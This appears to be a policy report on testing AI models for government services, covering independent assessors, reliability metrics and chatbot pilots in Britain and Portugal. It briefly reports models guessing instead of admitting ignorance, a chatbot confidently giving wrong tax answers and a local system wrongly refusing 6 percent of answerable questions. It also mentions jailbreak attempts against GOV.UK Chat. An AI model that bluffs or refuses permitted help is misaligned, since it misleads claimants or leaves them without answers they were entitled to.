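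METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. No outsider could have worked this out from released models alone. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which could have helped other developers speed up too.

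OpenAI made agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anyone can test the weights of a fully open public model for as long as they like, and the developer cannot redact what they find. But outsiders cannot see unreleased models or test results the developers chose to leave out. An embedded assessor could see both and raise a problem before the developers published the weights.

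### How to measure reliability

A benchmark score usually comes from asking a model each question once, so it shows how often the model succeeds across the questions but not whether it would succeed again on the same question.

If an agent that updates benefit records succeeds in 90 percent of independent runs, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, it would need to succeed in 98.7 percent of runs. Researchers call the stricter measure, which requires success in every run, "all-of-k", where k is the number of runs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a run should count as a success only if it leaves the records correct and causes no unwanted side effects.

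Some developers instead report whether a model succeeds at least once in several attempts. For the same agent and eight attempts, that figure is 99.999999 percent. This measure doesn't suit decisions about claimants, who each get only one. It is useful when a programmer can pick a version of the code that works, or when an attacker needs only one success. If the model's true success rate in the British network test is 20 percent, an attacker making ten attempts would have an 89 percent chance of at least one complete break-in.

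The 43 percent figure depends on the failures being random. A second agent might always handle nine types of claim correctly and always fail on the tenth. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates the two cases:

consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task.

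| Agent | Average success | Chance of eight successes on a randomly chosen task | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random in a tenth of runs | 90% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always fails on the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The second agent is much easier to use safely, because the office can send the tenth type of claim to its staff. But an agent that failed every task on every run would also score 1 for consistency, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. A small number of runs also inflates the score of an inconsistent agent. One that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2.

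Testers measure robustness to rewording by asking for the same thing in different words. If accuracy falls from 80 to 72 percent, the score is 72/80, or 0.9. They can also calculate this ratio after changing the format of a date or making a tool fail.

Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its success rate. If a model reports 90 percent confidence on each of 100 tasks and completes 70, the gap is 20 percentage points. A model that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and completes 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the tasks it failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure how often a model is more confident about a success than about a failure.

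The separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a serious violation in 1 percent. A benefits office would want to know which kind of agent it had, but couldn't tell from this score alone.

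### Agents have become more capable faster than they have become reliable

The Princeton team applied its 12 measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks about airline bookings. It ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings.

Over those two years accuracy rose a lot, while overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every attempt, even with the adjustable randomness in their word choice set to zero. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to attempt a task. This is mildly encouraging for governments that fund small models.

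Most models handled failing tools well, but several did noticeably worse when the testers merely reworded the instructions. Recent models were better calibrated than earlier ones and broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

None of the 15 models was publicly funded, and companies have since released stronger ones. Rabanser and colleagues used one agent design for each set of tasks, and another design might produce different results. They relied on an AI judge to find safety violations. They also dropped 24 of the 50 tasks in their airline test because other researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys. A ministry that sets a pass mark therefore needs to check its test as carefully as it checks the model.

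### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said that it did not know. In late 2026 the firm reported large differences between leading models:

| Model | Share of questions it failed to answer correctly on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
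| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The figure for Astra comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

A model with a higher guessing rate can still give fewer false answers overall, because the rate leaves out every question the model got right. In an invented example, one model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, so it gives false answers to 5.9 percent of all questions. Another answers only 40 percent correctly and guesses wrongly on 11 percent of the rest, or 6.6 percent of all questions. A public service should look at both the guessing rate and the total share of false answers, using questions from its own field.

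### Britain's GOV.UK Chat

Britain has tested a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, on real questions from the public. The chatbot searches the government's website for relevant guidance and gives it to a language model, which writes an answer. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built the chatbot, but the service depends on a private company's model, Anthropic's Claude, which it uses through Amazon's cloud.

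Civil servants tried to break early versions of GOV.UK Chat before the Government Digital Service (GDS) invited 1,000 people to a private pilot (GDS, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). Nearly 70 percent of users in that late 2023 test found the answers useful, but the answers were not accurate enough for an official website (GDS, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024).

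Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest measurement to 90 percent. Experts and automated tools marked the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance.

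The chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy rate covers only the questions it answered, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average.

User ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. After the app pilot, 73 percent of users found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. These ratings were almost the same as in 2023, although the answers had become much more accurate. The pilot percentages seem to come from only 45 survey responses, which would give them a margin of error of about 13 points.

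GDS counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. But the users were mostly ordinary members of the public. Skilled attackers might do better, and they can keep trying new methods.

GDS said that inaccurate answers often covered some parts of a question but not others. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), shows how misleading such an answer can be. LITRG put common tax questions to the chatbot in May 2026. The chatbot correctly explained whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it replied that no capital gains tax would arise. The tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe tax.

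The testers also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to pay back a winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No", which was right only if the person's total taxable income stayed under £35,000, a condition it mentioned later in the answer. LITRG found the chatbot less accurate on tax than the official figure of 90 percent, but it used a small sample and did not publish its own accuracy score.

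GDS made the chatbot available in its app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and announced the full launch in May (Government Digital Service, 2026, *GOV.UK Chat launches*). By then the app had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). If each of them asked one suitable question, about 50,000 would get an inaccurate answer at the rates found in the pilots.

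A pilot is also likely to miss rare but serious errors. If 1 answer in 10,000 would do someone real harm, there was an 87 percent chance that none of the 1,338 answers GDS reviewed in the app pilot was harmful. Among answers to 563,000 questions, about 56 would be. GDS would need to keep checking answers after the launch to find them.

GDS gave no cost for the service with these results. Its lead product manager, Sam Dub, said the team had also tested open-source models but chose the current one to get the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. GDS did not publish the scores from that comparison, which would show other governments how much accuracy they might lose by running a model themselves. The Open Data Institute has since made such comparisons easier by releasing the code and data for CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark that tests how truthfully any language model answers questions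 about British government services.

### A Portuguese chatbot on local machines

Researchers at the University of Lisbon compared the Portuguese government's public-services assistant on gov.pt, a commercial chatbot that a large technology company supplies, with a chatbot that runs on local computers. Their local model, Gervásio 70B, is a Portuguese adaptation of Meta's Llama. Portuguese and European public programmes helped pay for the research.

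The team wrote 146 questions and reworded each one with added background, making 292. A judge model compared every answer with the correct one and scored it from 0 to 5. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* gives these averages:

| System | Direct questions | Longer, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with government web pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
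| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with government web pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system did about as well as the commercial one, although rewording affected it slightly more. Access to the right web pages improved its answers more than the Portuguese training did. The team did not test the original Llama with the same web pages, so the results cannot show whether a government that supplied the pages would still benefit from adapting the model.

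The researchers built the local system themselves, so this was not an independent test. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which Gervásio 70B is based, and it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Human markers who did not know which system wrote each answer would settle that doubt.

The local system scored zero on 6 percent of the questions within its scope because it wrongly told users that it could not help. These failures were relatively harmless, since a person who gets that reply can phone an office, whereas someone who gets a confident wrong answer about tax may not know to check it. The system also declined 60 of 61 inappropriate requests, such as one asking it to diagnose depression, and the gov.pt assistant declined all 61.

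The researchers ran their system on a single machine with ten Nvidia L40 chips. The chips would cost $80,000 at an assumed $8,000 each, not counting the rest of the machine, electricity and staff. With 100 people using the system at once, 95 percent of short replies arrived within 30 seconds. With 500 people, that time rose to 89 seconds. A busy national service would therefore need several such machines or a smaller model. The 8-billion-parameter version could serve 500 people within 15 seconds, but its answers were much worse.
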